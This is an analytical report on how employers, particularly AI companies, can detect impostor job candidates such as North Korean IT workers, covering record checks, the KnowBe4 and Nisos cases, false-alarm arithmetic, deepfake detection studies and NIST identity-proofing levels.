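Once an employer knows how strictly to vet a role, it can start with the checks that don't require meeting the candidate: inspecting documents, searching records and contacting people who should know the candidate. Most of these checks provide much more evidence about the person named in the application than about whether the candidate is that person.

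### What each check establishes

Inspecting an identity document can reveal that somebody forged or altered it. If the document passes, a government probably issued it to a person of that name. A stolen document would pass too, so somebody still has to compare its photo with the candidate's face.

A background check can clear only the person whose name the candidate gives, who may not be the candidate. The employer should order the check itself. In the FBI's *Additional Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2023), American and South Korean officials advise employers to refuse background-check documents from unknown authorities, and suggest asking the candidate to sign a release so that the employer can run its own check.

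A call to a university or a former employer exposes an invented degree or job. It is less useful when the candidate has stolen a real person's career, because the university will truthfully confirm that someone of that name graduated. The call's reliability also depends on who supplied the phone number. *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere!*, a white paper by Grimes for the security training company KnowBe4, recommends accepting only references with business numbers and email addresses that the employer can confirm publicly. Even then, the business could be one of the front companies that North Korean workers have set up.

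Comparing photographs and contact details comes closer to testing whether candidates are who they claim to be. The real owner of a stolen identity may have a photograph, phone number or address online that differs from the candidate's. The 2023 guidance lists several profiles under one identity with different pictures as a warning sign. The comparison is weak when the owner has little information online, and weaker still when the owner has rented out the identity and will vouch for the impostor.

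Finally, an employer can compare applicants. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) recommends searching HR systems for different applicants with the same résumé text or contact details, because the workers have reused email addresses and phone numbers, particularly internet-based (VoIP) numbers. People who send dozens of applications a day under several personas, as the PurpleDelta operators did, are likely to reuse some details. Kyle Lagunas, an industry analyst, told ERE, a recruiting publication, that three references for one candidate will sometimes come from the same internet address. His firm's report calls this kind of evidence the most reliable fraud signal on the market, but that seems too strong, since he also says it works because people are not very sophisticated about their references.

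### The KnowBe4 case

KnowBe4 hired an impostor in 2024 and published an account of it eight days after catching him. Sjouwerman (2024), then the chief executive, wrote in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* that the company needed a software engineer for its internal AI team.

The successful candidate called himself Kyle and posed as a US-born citizen who had studied in Hong Kong and worked for several large American companies. He used the name and personal details of a real American without that person's consent. He gave four video interviews, and staff confirmed that he looked like the photograph on his application. His references were very positive and his background check was clear.

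Grimes explains that the check looked mainly for criminal acts and other traditional warning signs. The company knew that it would catch an invented identity but had not expected a stolen one. The company also made more obvious mistakes. Sjouwerman's review found inconsistent names in the background check, and Sjouwerman (2024) later admitted in *North Korean IT Worker Threat* that staff had contacted the references only by email.

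The candidate's identity card was a valid American one with only the picture changed. Other security firms told KnowBe4 that the forgery was better than those they had received. The portrait he submitted for the HR system was a stock photograph with his face added using AI. Sjouwerman saw no reason to think that AI played any part in the interviews or the résumé, although people sometimes call the episode a deepfake interview because of the portrait.

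He also thought the man on camera had very likely worked at the companies on the résumé and done the work it described. If the man had worked there under the same stolen name, a phone call to those companies might have helped him, because people there would have remembered him as Kyle.

After accepting the job, he gave a plausible excuse for having his laptop sent to an address he had not mentioned before. At 9:55 pm on 15 July, soon after somebody switched it on, the laptop's monitoring software raised an alert. The user was trying to install password-stealing malware and alter the session logs. A member of the security team, not yet suspecting an impostor, messaged him to offer help. He replied that he was following a router guide to fix a slow connection, said he could not take a call and then stopped answering. The team disconnected the laptop from the network at about 10:20 pm. KnowBe4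 shared its evidence with the FBI and the security firm Mandiant, and concluded that he was a North Korean IT worker.

KnowBe4 caught the new hire because he tried to install malware on his first evening. KnowBe4 (2024) says its software blocked the malware before it ran, and that he could open little more than email, chat and video calls because new staff have limited access until they finish their initial training. If he had quietly started work, the malware alerts would not have gone off, and nothing in his file would have prompted anyone to investigate him.

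KnowBe4 then made ten changes. Recruiters now speak to references by phone, check whether phone numbers are internet-based, search for candidates' public profiles and compare suspicious addresses with property and court records. They take doubts to the head of security. The company began moving to a new screening provider that looks for forged documents and matches candidates' faces to their documents. It sends laptops only to the address on the application or to a shop that checks the recipient's identity, and Sjouwerman believes this rule alone would have stopped Kyle. He decided against requiring in-person interviews for all hires because they would not scale.

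Recruiters found other suspicious applicants already in the system through two easy-to-check signs, internet phone numbers and the way an email address is put together. Sjouwerman doesn't say how many honest applicants had the same features. The publicity did not deter the impostors, who were still applying in February 2025, according to *KnowBe4 Interviews a Fake North Korean Employee* (Grimes, 2025).

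KnowBe4's description of what went wrong is probably reliable, because the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure in its own hiring. But KnowBe4 sells training against deception, so the account also serves as advertising, and its claim that nothing was lost is harder for outsiders to check.

### The FBI's advice and what language models have changed

In July 2025, the FBI advised employers to look for misspellings in identity documents and to compare photographs and contact details with social media, portfolio websites and payment platforms. It told them to verify past jobs and degrees directly with the businesses and universities. It also recommended comparing all employees' payment accounts, flagging any that share bank details or were opened with similar documents, and withholding system access until the background check is complete. Its January 2025 notice had also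 advised checking résumés for typos and unusual wording.

The advice to suspect awkward English in a résumé is the most outdated, because anyone can now get flawless English from a chatbot. Suspecting polished text instead would be no better. In a Gartner (2025) survey of 3,290 job candidates in late 2024, 39% said they had used AI while applying, and about half of those had used it to write a résumé or cover letter. Awkward sentences may now be more typical of an honest applicant writing in a second language without help. A misspelling on a passport is still suspicious, because the passport office, not the applicant, writes the text.

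In *Making Talk Cheap*, a study of the job platform Freelancer.com, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before language models spread, tailoring an application better by one standard deviation helped a worker as much as asking $26 less for the job. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. After language models spread, employers would pay a much smaller premium for workers who tailored their applications, and tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the work.

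*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform's introduction of an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between cover letter tailoring and employer replies fell by 52%. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which reflects past work on the platform, rose by 22%.

Both studies examine whether applications on a platform for short freelance jobs reveal ability, not whether applicants use false identities. But the shift that Cui and colleagues observed, from cover letters toward track records, would help some impostors because it makes impersonating a real engineer with a good record more valuable. Amazon's security chief says the North Korean workers now do this.

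Portfolio websites and profile pictures have also become weaker evidence, since AI can generate both. The advice that has held up best is to check facts outside the application that better writing can't change, such as whether a university has a record of the degree or whether two employees are paid into one bank account. The workers can still prepare for some checks. The July notice warns that facilitators help them pay for background-check programs as well as AI models. Before applying, an impostor could use such a program to see roughly what an employer's search would return.

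### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and 20 of them are impostors. The employer compares everyone's contact details with public sources. Assume that this comparison flags 80% of the impostors and mistakenly flags 5% of the genuine applicants. It then flags 16 impostors and 49 genuine applicants (5% of 980), so only about 25% of the 65 flags are right. The share is this low because genuine applicants far outnumber impostors, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

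Suppose the employer can also send a former manager a photograph of the applicant and ask whether it shows the right person. Assume this check exposes 90% of impostors and wrongly casts doubt on 1% of genuine applicants, and that its errors are independent of those in the contact comparison. The results depend on how the employer combines the two checks.

| When the employer flags an applicant | Impostors flagged | Impostors missed | Genuine applicants flagged | Flags that are right |
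|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details look wrong | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Former manager casts doubt | 18 | 2 | 9.8 | 65% |
| Both | 14.4 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 97% |
| Either | 19.6 | 0.4 | 58.3 | 25% |

Requiring both flags nearly eliminates false alarms, and the employer has to call managers only for the 65 people whose contact details looked wrong, but five or six impostors get through. Acting on either flag catches almost all the impostors (the 18 whom the managers expose, plus 1.6 of the two they miss). However, it also flags 58 genuine people, and the employer has to call a manager for every applicant whose details looked fine.

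For a job with access to model weights, it makes sense to look more closely at any candidate who raises either flag. About 78 follow-up conversations are a reasonable amount of work to fill such a job. Rejecting all 78 people would be unfair to 58 of them, and the employer might lose the best candidate.

The share of correct flags also depends heavily on how many impostors apply, so two recruiters using the same tool could disagree about whether it works. If only one of the 1,000 applicants were an impostor, the contact comparison would produce about 50 false alarms and, on average, less than one correct flag. At the vacancy that Sam Rubin described, where more than 90% of the applications appeared to be North Korean, the same comparison would flag about 720 impostors and five genuine people.

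Lagunas gave ERE an example of what happens when people ignore this. One of the world's largest technology companies switched on a feature that flagged suspicious email and internet addresses. It produced so many false positives that the flags became useless, and hiring managers made matters worse by treating each flag as proof of fraud. The story is second-hand and has no numbers, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

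### Checks that depend on the same stolen identity

The table assumes that impostors who pass one check are no more likely than other impostors to pass the next. This is far from true for record searches, because a stolen identity that passes one tends to pass them all.

Suppose that 16 of the 20 impostors have invented their identities and four have stolen real ones. A search of official records exposes the 16, because the people they claim to be don't exist, but clears the other four. The employer then buys four more searches, covering credit, criminal record, degree and past employment. These miss the same four people, because each search returns the records of the real owner of the name, who has a good credit history and did go to university. If the five searches were independent and each caught 80% of impostors, the chance that any of the 20 would pass all five would be less than 1%.

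False alarms would also increase with each search. If each search wrongly flags 5% of genuine applicants, and the errors are unrelated, the five searches together flag about 222 of the 980. The employer would annoy many candidates and still miss the four most capable impostors.

E-Verify, the American government's system for checking whether new hires may work in the country, has shown this weakness in practice. It compares the details an employer enters with Social Security and Homeland Security records. FCW's *E-Verify fails to catch half of unauthorized workers, study reveals* (2010) described an official evaluation by the research firm Westat, which estimated that the system had cleared about 54% of the unauthorised workers it checked in 2007 and 2008, mainly because of identity fraud. The data are old, and these workers may have had worse documents than a state-run operation can obtain.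 But NumbersUSA (2025), a group that campaigns for E-Verify, concedes that the system still cannot flag a stolen Social Security number, although photo matching helps somewhat.

E-Verify rarely flags people who are entitled to work. According to USCIS, the agency that runs it, only 0.3% of cases in spring 2010 produced an erroneous initial mismatch, so a mismatch is worth investigating. Employers mostly see confirmations, which are almost no evidence against a stolen identity. Jenks told Congress that the system confirmed 97.8% of 21.3 million new hires almost instantly in the first half of the 2025 fiscal year.

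A further check adds information only if it tests something the thief did not get along with the name. He needs a phone he can answer, an address where he can receive a laptop and a bank account he can take money from, and these will often differ from the real owner's. A manager from a past job who knew the real person would not recognise the thief's photograph, but this check fails if the thief held that job himself under the stolen name, as Kyle may have done.

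In Built In's *How to Spot — and Stop — Fake Job Applicants*, an HR leader describes "Jo", who had changed his mailing address, performed unevenly in interviews and given references that nobody could verify. Any one of these might have had an innocent explanation, but the combination led the company to investigate, and it never gave him access to its systems.

### How common applicant fraud is

The figure of 20 impostors per 1,000 applicants is invented, and the published surveys do not provide a good replacement.

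The most useful figure comes from a 2025 survey of 3,000 candidates by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Six per cent admitted that they had posed as someone else in an interview or let someone pose as them. Some people will have hidden it, and the figure includes friends doing each other favours. It also counts people, who may have cheated in only one of many applications, so it doesn't mean that 6% of applications are fraudulent. Gartner's better-known figure, that one in four candidate profiles will be fake by 2028, is a forecast, and the announcement doesn't explain how Gartner made it.

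Many surveys measure how many employers have ever met a fraudulent candidate. Fortune (2025) cited one by the career platform Resume Genius in which 17% of hiring managers had encountered deepfakes in video interviews, and SHRM, an association of HR professionals, cites another by the software company Greenhouse with a figure of 18%. These are percentages of managers, so they are compatible with deepfakes being rare among candidates, even if every manager identified them correctly. If one interviewee in a thousand used a deepfake, a manager who had interviewed 200 people would have an 18% chance of having met at least one.

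Other numbers are large because they use a loose definition. *93% of Job Seekers Lie During the Hiring Process* (2026), from the background-check company GCheck, combines lying with embellishment, so it counts anyone who has slightly exaggerated a role such as team leader. First Advantage, which also sells background checks, reports in *Candidate fraud surges as trust erodes on both sides* that 76% of hiring professionals had come across false employment details and 45% had dealt with misrepresented identities.

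Employers also find more fraud when they look harder. HRTechEdge reported a survey by the screening company HireRight in which 7% of large firms had found no discrepancies in the previous year, compared with 41% of small and medium-sized ones. Large firms hire more people and may attract more liars, but they can also afford more checks. In a survey by the recruitment company LHH (2026), 37% of HR teams had suspected in the past year that someone other than the candidate was doing the interview. Only 18% of respondents were very confident that they could detect AI-assisted fraud, so these suspicions are weak evidence of how often candidates use stand-ins.

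Huntress, a security company, reports in *Inside the Numbers* that a commercial screening tool flagged 23.2% of its applicants as a fraud risk between September and November 2025. Huntress does not say how many turned out to be fraudulent, and the share can't be estimated from the 23.2% without the tool's error rates. If the tool catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of genuine applicants, about 24% of the applicants were frauds. If it still catches 80% but wrongly flags 20% of genuine applicants, about 5% were frauds.

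None of these surveys thoroughly verified the identities of a random sample of applicants and published the number of confirmed impostors. A company that did this with a few hundred applicants could get a much better estimate.

### How accurate the searches are

There is better research on the accuracy of criminal record searches. *The Problem with Criminal Records* (Stewart and Lageson, 2024) compared official state records for 101 people with private background checks. In federally regulated checks, 60% of the participants had at least one charge listed that was not theirs (a false positive), and 90% had at least one real charge missing (a false negative). The figures for unregulated checks, such as popular "people search" websites, were similar, at 50% and 92%.

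At least nine in ten participants must have had a criminal history, because a search can only miss charges that exist. The study's error rates would therefore greatly overstate those for ordinary applicants, most of whom have no charges to miss. The researchers attributed the errors to mismatched data, missing case outcomes and incorrect entries, which could affect anybody whose details resemble someone else's. An employer that finds a conviction should therefore confirm with the court that it belongs to the candidate. An empty report does not prove that the candidate has no criminal history.

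Nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for impostors, so we don't know how often document inspections or reference calls expose them. An AI company could estimate its own rate by having some employees apply for jobs under the identities of consenting colleagues, without telling the recruiters, and counting how many reach an offer.

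## Interviewing with the camera on

Record checks can't confirm that the candidate is the person in the records. A video interview is usually the first time anyone at the company sees the candidate's face, but this is weaker evidence of identity than one might expect. KnowBe4's Kyle passed four such interviews.

### The FBI's procedure for virtual meetings

In its July 2025 notice, the FBI advises employers to have candidates come in for fingerprinting or a drug test when possible, which tests both their identity and their claimed location. It recommends video only when a meeting must be virtual, with several precautions that each test something different.

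The employer should insist on video, which shows that somebody is present and lets the interviewer compare the face with the photograph on the identity document. Candidates should also turn off any blurred or artificial background. The FBI doesn't give a reason for this advice, but seeing the room lets the interviewer check whether it fits the candidate's story and whether anybody else is there.

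To check their location, the candidate should then point the camera out of a window while the interviewer asks about the place they claim to be in and the place on their identity documents. Even the light outside can help, because when it is three in the afternoon in Florida in summer, it is three in the morning in Shenyang.

The FBI also suggests asking candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, because this "may prompt a malfunction in AI generated video" and reveal that the face on the screen is fake.

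The employer should save images from the interview and compare them with later meetings, since sometimes one person passes the interview and another does the work. It has to repeat the comparison to check that it is still dealing with the same person, for example on the first working day and at a few unannounced times afterwards. Software could do the matching where the law on biometric data allows it.

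In January 2025, the FBI (2025) also suggested asking candidates "soft" questions about details of their location or education. These test whether candidates know the places where they claim to live or have studied.

### Altered faces, stand-ins and borrowed answers

An impostor can use software to make his face resemble the photograph on a stolen document. He can send a stand-in, who shows his own face but will not be the one doing the work. Or he can appear as himself and read out answers from a chatbot, as the PurpleDelta operators did. Reading answers hides a lack of skill or poor English, but people applying under their real names do it too, so it is not in itself evidence of a false identity.

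The table shows how much each precaution helps against each deception.

| Precaution and what it tests | Altered face | Stand-in | Answers from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on (presence) | Only if the alteration shows | No help | If the candidate is visibly reading |
| Clear background (surroundings) | Little help | Little help | If a helper is in view |
| Window and local questions (location) | If the impostor is somewhere else | No help if the stand-in lives there | If the candidate is somewhere else |
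| Hand before the face (real face) | Sometimes | No help | No help |
| Saved images (same person over time) | If a different face appears later | If somebody else appears later | No help |
| Unscripted questions (knowledge) | If he doesn't know the life he claims | If he doesn't know the application | If the answer comes late or is wrong |

Turning the camera on won't expose a willing stand-in. He has a real face, so he passes the hand test, and if he lives in the right city, he passes the window test too. Saved images help only when a different person turns up later. The FBI warns that facilitators attend meetings as well as interviews, and if the same person attends both, the images will match. A manager could still ask the employee to explain a code change he made the day before, which a stand-in might struggle to do.

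Stand-ins do not seem hard to find. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 adverts on RentAHuman.ai, a website where AI agents and people hire humans for small jobs. Four were for acting under someone else's identity, at a median of $60 an hour, the highest rate for any kind of abuse they found. Four adverts on one new website are weak evidence of how common stand-ins are, but they show that people can advertise for one without using a criminal forum.

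Candidates can also combine these deceptions. According to Nisos, an American company that investigates employment fraud, a skilled person sometimes does a technical test off camera while the official candidate talks on screen. An interviewer can make this harder by asking the candidate to explain each step while typing.

The FBI's visual checks might not have exposed Kyle, because he seems to have shown his own face and had changed the picture on the identity card. Questions about the view from his window might have caught him if he was abroad.

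### The Nisos interviews

In June 2025, a man applied to Nisos for a remote job as lead AI architect. He claimed to have more than ten years of experience and to live in Palm Beach Gardens, Florida. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* lists what made the hiring team suspicious. His résumé repeated phrases from the job advert, and in it he claimed to have used tools before they existed. He had a new email address and an internet phone number, and résumés on other websites gave conflicting versions of his career.

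Jared Hudson, the chief technology officer, interviewed the candidate first. According to NBC News' *He was a perfect hire*, which calls the candidate Jo, Hudson found Jo's English poorer than expected and noticed unusually long pauses before his answers. Hudson compared the conversation to talking with a politician reading from a teleprompter. Jo's eyes moved as if he were reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI program was listening to the questions and displaying answers.

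Magen Gicinto, the head of HR, held the second interview on 24 June and had prepared a trap. She told Jo she had heard that a Hurricane George had recently hit Florida, and asked how his house was. There had been no such hurricane. Jo looked off-screen, said "How can I say?", then answered that luckily his place was fine. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) notes that he used the same phrase to begin other answers he could not have scripted, apparently to gain time while the chatbot wrote. A few minutes after the hurricane question, Gicinto asked him to share his screen, and he logged off.

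Nisos is slightly inconsistent about the storm. Its blog post dates the hurricane to 1998 and then calls it fabricated, while its research report describes a fake storm from the previous week. A real Hurricane Georges hit Florida in 1998, but all the accounts agree that the storm Jo confirmed had not just happened.

Most employers would have rejected him at this point. Nisos decided to play along because outsiders rarely get to watch such an operation. About two weeks later, Gicinto offered him a $5,000 retainer for urgent AI work, and he accepted immediately. Nisos alerted the FBI and sent him a laptop with monitoring software. He used it to log in to his team's messaging system.

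Over about three months, Nisos identified a network of at least 20 suspected North Korean workers who had applied for at least 160,000 jobs. Jo had applied for about 5,000 in roughly a year and held three jobs at once. The workers used only each other as references, and their team captains docked their pay by a dollar for every mistake in an application. Five American companies employed people from the network. Nisos warned the employers it could identify, most of which had not known. Jo returned the laptop in September, having received no work or pay from Nisos.

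An AI company should not keep a suspected impostor on to see what he does, as Nisos did. Nisos investigates this kind of fraud professionally and had coordinated with the FBI. An ordinary employer that does the same could expose its own systems, and it may break sanctions law if it pays him. It can learn nearly as much that is useful for its hiring by ending the process and reporting the application.

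### Questions with checkable answers

The hurricane question worked because the interviewer knew the right answer, and a resident of Palm Beach Gardens would have known it immediately. Jo could not prepare for a question about a storm that Gicinto had made up, as he could for questions about his career. He also had to answer while the interviewer watched, so she could see the delay and his glance at the other screen.

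Still, this was one question to one man whom Nisos already suspected, and nobody has published how many honest candidates would fail the same test. An honest Floridian might say that his house was fine because he assumed Gicinto meant some minor storm, or because he didn't want to correct the person who decides whether to hire him. The trick will probably also become less effective, because a chatbot that searches current news can point out that there was no hurricane.

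Questions with a true premise are fairer, and an interviewer can ask them of every candidate. Someone who claims to have lived in a city for ten years should be able to describe the trip from home to the airport, which the interviewer can check on a map. Someone who claims to have built a payment system should be able to explain what broke first and how the team found out. The interviewer can ask about the incident again later in the call, or ask a former colleague about it. A chatbot can invent a plausible failure, but the story would also have to match the colleague's account.

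Eye movements are weaker evidence than wrong answers. Many people look at a second monitor or their notes, and somebody speaking a second language may well say "How can I say?" while searching for a word. Hudson was right to be suspicious of Jo's pauses and glances, but they were a reason to ask better questions. Rejecting Jo over them would have meant using a rule that also rejects many nervous or foreign candidates.

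### How well people recognise fakes

Recent experiments have mostly tested people on recorded clips, so their results apply only roughly to live interviews. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, had about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, label silent five-second clips as real or fake. The volunteers correctly labelled 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes from the newest video generators.

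Those fakes were entirely artificial scenes, whereas an impostor in an interview would more likely replace only his face. The volunteers also watched some face-swapped clips. They recognised 69% of those made with a program called FaceFusion, but only 43% (20 out of 46) of those made with another called InSwapper. These percentages somewhat overstate the volunteers' ability to spot fakes, because people who call about a quarter of real videos fake will also call about a quarter of perfect fakes fake.

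Other experiments had better results. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants identified 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), researchers gave 24 participants a name and asked whether the speaker was that person, which is closer to what a recruiter has to decide. The participants accepted about 27% of the manipulated clips.

People are also poor judges of their own performance. The 110 participants in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) answered correctly about 64% to 66% of the time, depending on the set of videos, but their average confidence was about 77%. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were just as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes. A recruiter's certainty that a candidate looked real is therefore weak evidence that the candidate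 was real.

An interviewer has some advantages over the volunteers in *DF26*, since an interview lasts much longer than five seconds and the interviewer can ask the candidate to move. But an interviewer is also busy listening to the answers and usually has no reason to suspect a fake, whereas the volunteers knew they were looking for fakes, and half of their clips were fake.

### Detection software and the hand test

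Detection software can be much less accurate on newer fakes. Researchers often score a detector by how often it rates a random fake video as more suspicious than a random real one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, which scored between 76% and 94% on a collection of deepfakes from 2025 but between 44% and 70% on the newest generated videos. Retraining the best detector on the output of one recent generator raised its average score from 76% to 82%, but retraining it on the output of another lowered the score to 72%. An employer that buys a detector should ask which programs the vendor has tested it against, and when.

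An interviewer can also test for a deepfake by asking the candidate to perform an action. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking suspicious callers to turn their head to the side, press on their nose or turn around. Deepfake programs at the time either could not show such movements or produced obvious errors, and the paper argued that this put defenders ahead of attackers.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this idea on live video. Six volunteers completed 108 sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with someone else's, using FaceFusion or another program, DeepFaceLive. In each session they sat still for two seconds and then performed five to nine actions in random order, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face. The detector scored 88% while they sat still and 99% when the researchers averaged its results over the actions. Some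 of the improvement may come from watching for longer.

The detector did worst against FaceFusion when volunteers covered part of their face with a hand, scoring 84%, compared with 91% when they sat still. This is probably because the researchers had set FaceFusion to keep objects in front of the face visible, but they did not test it without that setting. Against DeepFaceLive, the detector scored slightly better when volunteers covered their face than when they sat still, but with so few people the difference could be chance. Against both programs, it scored higher when volunteers turned their head (93% and 94%) than when they covered their face, though this difference could also be chance.

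Volunteers with a swapped face typically took 3.6 to 4.0 seconds to complete an action, compared with 3.1 seconds with their own face, and the difference was clearest when they covered their face with a hand. Software can measure the delay, but an interviewer would hardly notice it, and a slow connection could have the same effect.

The FBI's hand test still has some support, but not much. Firc and colleagues' 84% comes from software judging faces partly covered by a hand, so it doesn't measure how accurately a recruiter could judge a candidate's wave. If the face flickers or slides over the fingers, the interviewer has good reason to stop and check, but a face that stays intact is very little evidence that it is real. The test takes a few seconds, so it is worth keeping as one of several movements the interviewer asks for in an unpredictable order.

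Software that decides on its own whether a face is fake would cause more trouble. Firc and colleagues' complete system missed 2.8% of the sessions with swapped faces and rejected 11.1% of the genuine ones. If ten out of 1,000 interviewees used altered faces, a system with these error rates would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 110 genuine people, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. The error rates are uncertain because all six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group and the researchers excluded sessions that timed out.

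Other methods are further from everyday use in hiring. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) describes a test that makes the caller's phone vibrate and looks for the blur this should cause in a real face. Its reported accuracy is above 95%, but it works only on smartphones, and most candidates for engineering jobs probably use a computer. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) proposes estimating where on the screen the caller is looking.

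Even a perfect detector only warns the employer that something is wrong. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) points out that the warning can come too late or be ignored. It cites a 2026 case in Japan in which an employer avoided hiring a suspected deepfake applicant without having to prove that the video was fake. The applicant withdrew when the employer required him to attend in person, and later checks linked the identity he had submitted to a real executive.

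Politeness can also stop people from acting. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) describes live interviews with 14 people in which one of the two interviewers spoke with a synthetic voice. None showed any suspicion during the call. Four said afterwards that they had been suspicious, and several explained that it would have been impolite to say so. A recruiter may likewise feel rude asking a stranger to wave at the camera. Asking is easier if the company has every candidate do it and the recruiter can say so.

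### Asking candidates to insult Kim Jong Un

One popular test is to ask the candidate to insult Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader. VPNCentral's *North Korean IT worker exposed in interview after refusing anti-Kim remark* describes a case where this apparently worked. The idea is plausible because North Korea severely punishes disrespect towards its leader, and its IT workers operate in teams, so a colleague might hear the insult and report it.

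Refusing to insult Kim Jong Un is some evidence against a candidate who claims to be from Ohio, has already failed the questions about Ohio and ends the call when asked. Agreeing to insult him is almost no evidence in the candidate's favour, because a hired American stand-in, an impostor from any country other than North Korea or a spy for another state can do so without risk. North Korean supervisors can also permit their workers to say the words, and they have a reason to now that the test is well known.

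Honest candidates may refuse as well. Some will think the request unprofessional or suspect that the interview is a scam, and others may have relatives in North Korea or object to insulting anyone. If one honest candidate in 50 refused, about 20 would refuse in 1,000 interviews, and they could easily outnumber the North Koreans. Recruiters would also be tempted to ask only people who look or sound Korean, which is unfair to them and would miss anyone hiding behind another face. A question about the candidate's own city takes no longer and works against impostors of every nationality.

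### Candidates who keep the camera off

IC3 lists refusing video meetings as a warning sign, but some candidates have good reasons to refuse. A candidate may have a disability or medical condition that makes video difficult, or an internet connection too slow for it. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may not want to show the view from their window. Candidates who share a room may object only to showing the background, and could show it briefly at the start and then blur it.

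The employer can let these candidates interview by phone and check their identity separately. An interviewer can judge engineering skill from a conversation and shared code without seeing the candidate's face. To confirm identity and location, the employer can use in-person fingerprinting or a drug test, which the FBI prefers to video. Fingerprinting is the better choice because a drug test collects medical information that the employer doesn't need for this purpose. Before making a final offer, the employer should arrange and pay for the appointment near the candidate's claimed home.

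Employers should offer this alternative to every candidate, so that nobody has to disclose a disability or explain a family situation to a recruiter. Impostors can choose it too, but they would have to appear in person or find a facilitator willing to appear for them. The company will have no interview images to compare with the person who later starts work, so whoever conducts the appointment can take a photograph with the candidate's consent.

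## Verifying identity in person

When a candidate appears in person, software can't alter the face the checker sees. The checker can look and feel for tampering on the passport, run it through a reader, and compare its photograph with the candidate. The checker can also take a fingerprint or a new photograph so the company can later check whether the same person is doing the work.

KnowBe4's Kyle would have found such an appointment difficult. His identity card was real, but its photo had been altered, which a trained person holding the card might have spotted. If he was abroad, he would also have had to send someone who didn't look like the man KnowBe4 had interviewed four times, though KnowBe4 would have noticed only if it compared the two faces.

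### What NIST requires at each level

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are a common reference for identity proofing. NIST wrote them for organisations that give people accounts on online services. A private employer doesn't have to follow them, but they are detailed enough to copy.

The volume on proofing, SP 800-63A-4, has three identity assurance levels, IAL1 to IAL3. The table summarises them from NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*.

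| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Online or on site | Online or on site | On site, with a trained agent taking part |
| Evidence of identity | One item, which can be "fair" | One "superior" item, two "strong" ones, or one "strong" and one "fair" | Same as IAL2 |
| Fingerprint, face image or other biometric sample | Optional | Optional | The organisation must take one and keep it |
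| First login device | Can go by post | Can go by post | The organisation issues or registers it on site |

A student or employee card counts as fair evidence. A passport with an electronic chip can count as superior evidence only if the checker verifies the digital signature on the chip's contents. A forger can replace the printed photograph but can't produce a valid signature for a new photograph, so comparing the candidate's face with the photograph on the chip would expose a changed picture like Kyle's. At every level, NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* also call for a search of death records, which should stop the simplest uses of a dead American's identity.

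IAL2 would work poorly against the North Korean scheme if the employer mailed a code to the applicant's confirmed address and asked for it back, which is one of the methods IAL2 permits. NIST warns that relatives and close associates can intercept the letter. A facilitator who rents out his own name and address would be able to open it himself, because it would be addressed to him.

IAL3 requires no more documents than IAL2, but it is stronger because the organisation controls the setting. The agent checks that the documents are genuine and that the applicant owns the strongest one, usually by comparing the applicant's face with the portrait, either by eye or with software. NIST's summary table requires this comparison for all the evidence, while the main text requires it only for the strongest item, so a cautious employer would check every item. If the agent and the applicant are in the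 same room, the agent must also check the part of the body being sampled for putty, glue or other artificial material, and make sure that the biometric sample comes from the applicant. The agent needs training to recognise manipulation and coercion, and a discreet way to report suspicions.

NIST also accepts a remote session at a kiosk, where a live agent watches over high-resolution video and sees everything the applicant does. The organisation owns the kiosk, protects it from tampering and reads the documents with built-in scanners. A video call from the candidate's home can't reach IAL3, even with a live agent watching, because the candidate controls the camera and could feed altered video into the call.

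Afterwards, the organisation must send a notice to an address it has confirmed as the applicant's, preferably by post. If the identity is stolen, its real owner may learn of the theft this way.

IAL3 establishes only who came to the session, so somebody who lends out his identity can pass by attending with his own passport and giving his own fingerprints.

### Five ways to check a candidate

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, because NIST and the FBI give no delays or prices.

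| Option | Strength | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final interview at an office | High, because it tests identity and skill together | Days to weeks | Travel for every finalist |
| Onboarding on site | High, because colleagues see the person work for several days | Little, if the job starts there | Travel and lodging for every hire |
| Visit to a trusted agent near the candidate | Medium to high, depending on the agent | A few days | A fee and a short trip |
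| Fingerprinting | Low unless the company compares the prints again later | A few days | A fee and a short trip |
| Supervised video check | Low to medium, because the candidate controls the camera | Hours | A small fee |

An office interview is a strong identity check because a facilitator who only stands in for the real worker would have to explain code to an engineer without help. A facilitator who was a competent programmer could still pass, but competent programmers can find safer, better-paid work.

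A trusted agent could be an employee at another office, a partner company or a commercial proofing service. The employer should choose the agent and receive the photograph directly from them, just as it shouldn't rely on a phone number the candidate supplies for a reference. Agents can also be dishonest. NIST warns that collusion is possible whenever staff take part in the checks, and requires controls against it. For jobs with access to model weights, a second person could review the documents and the photograph.

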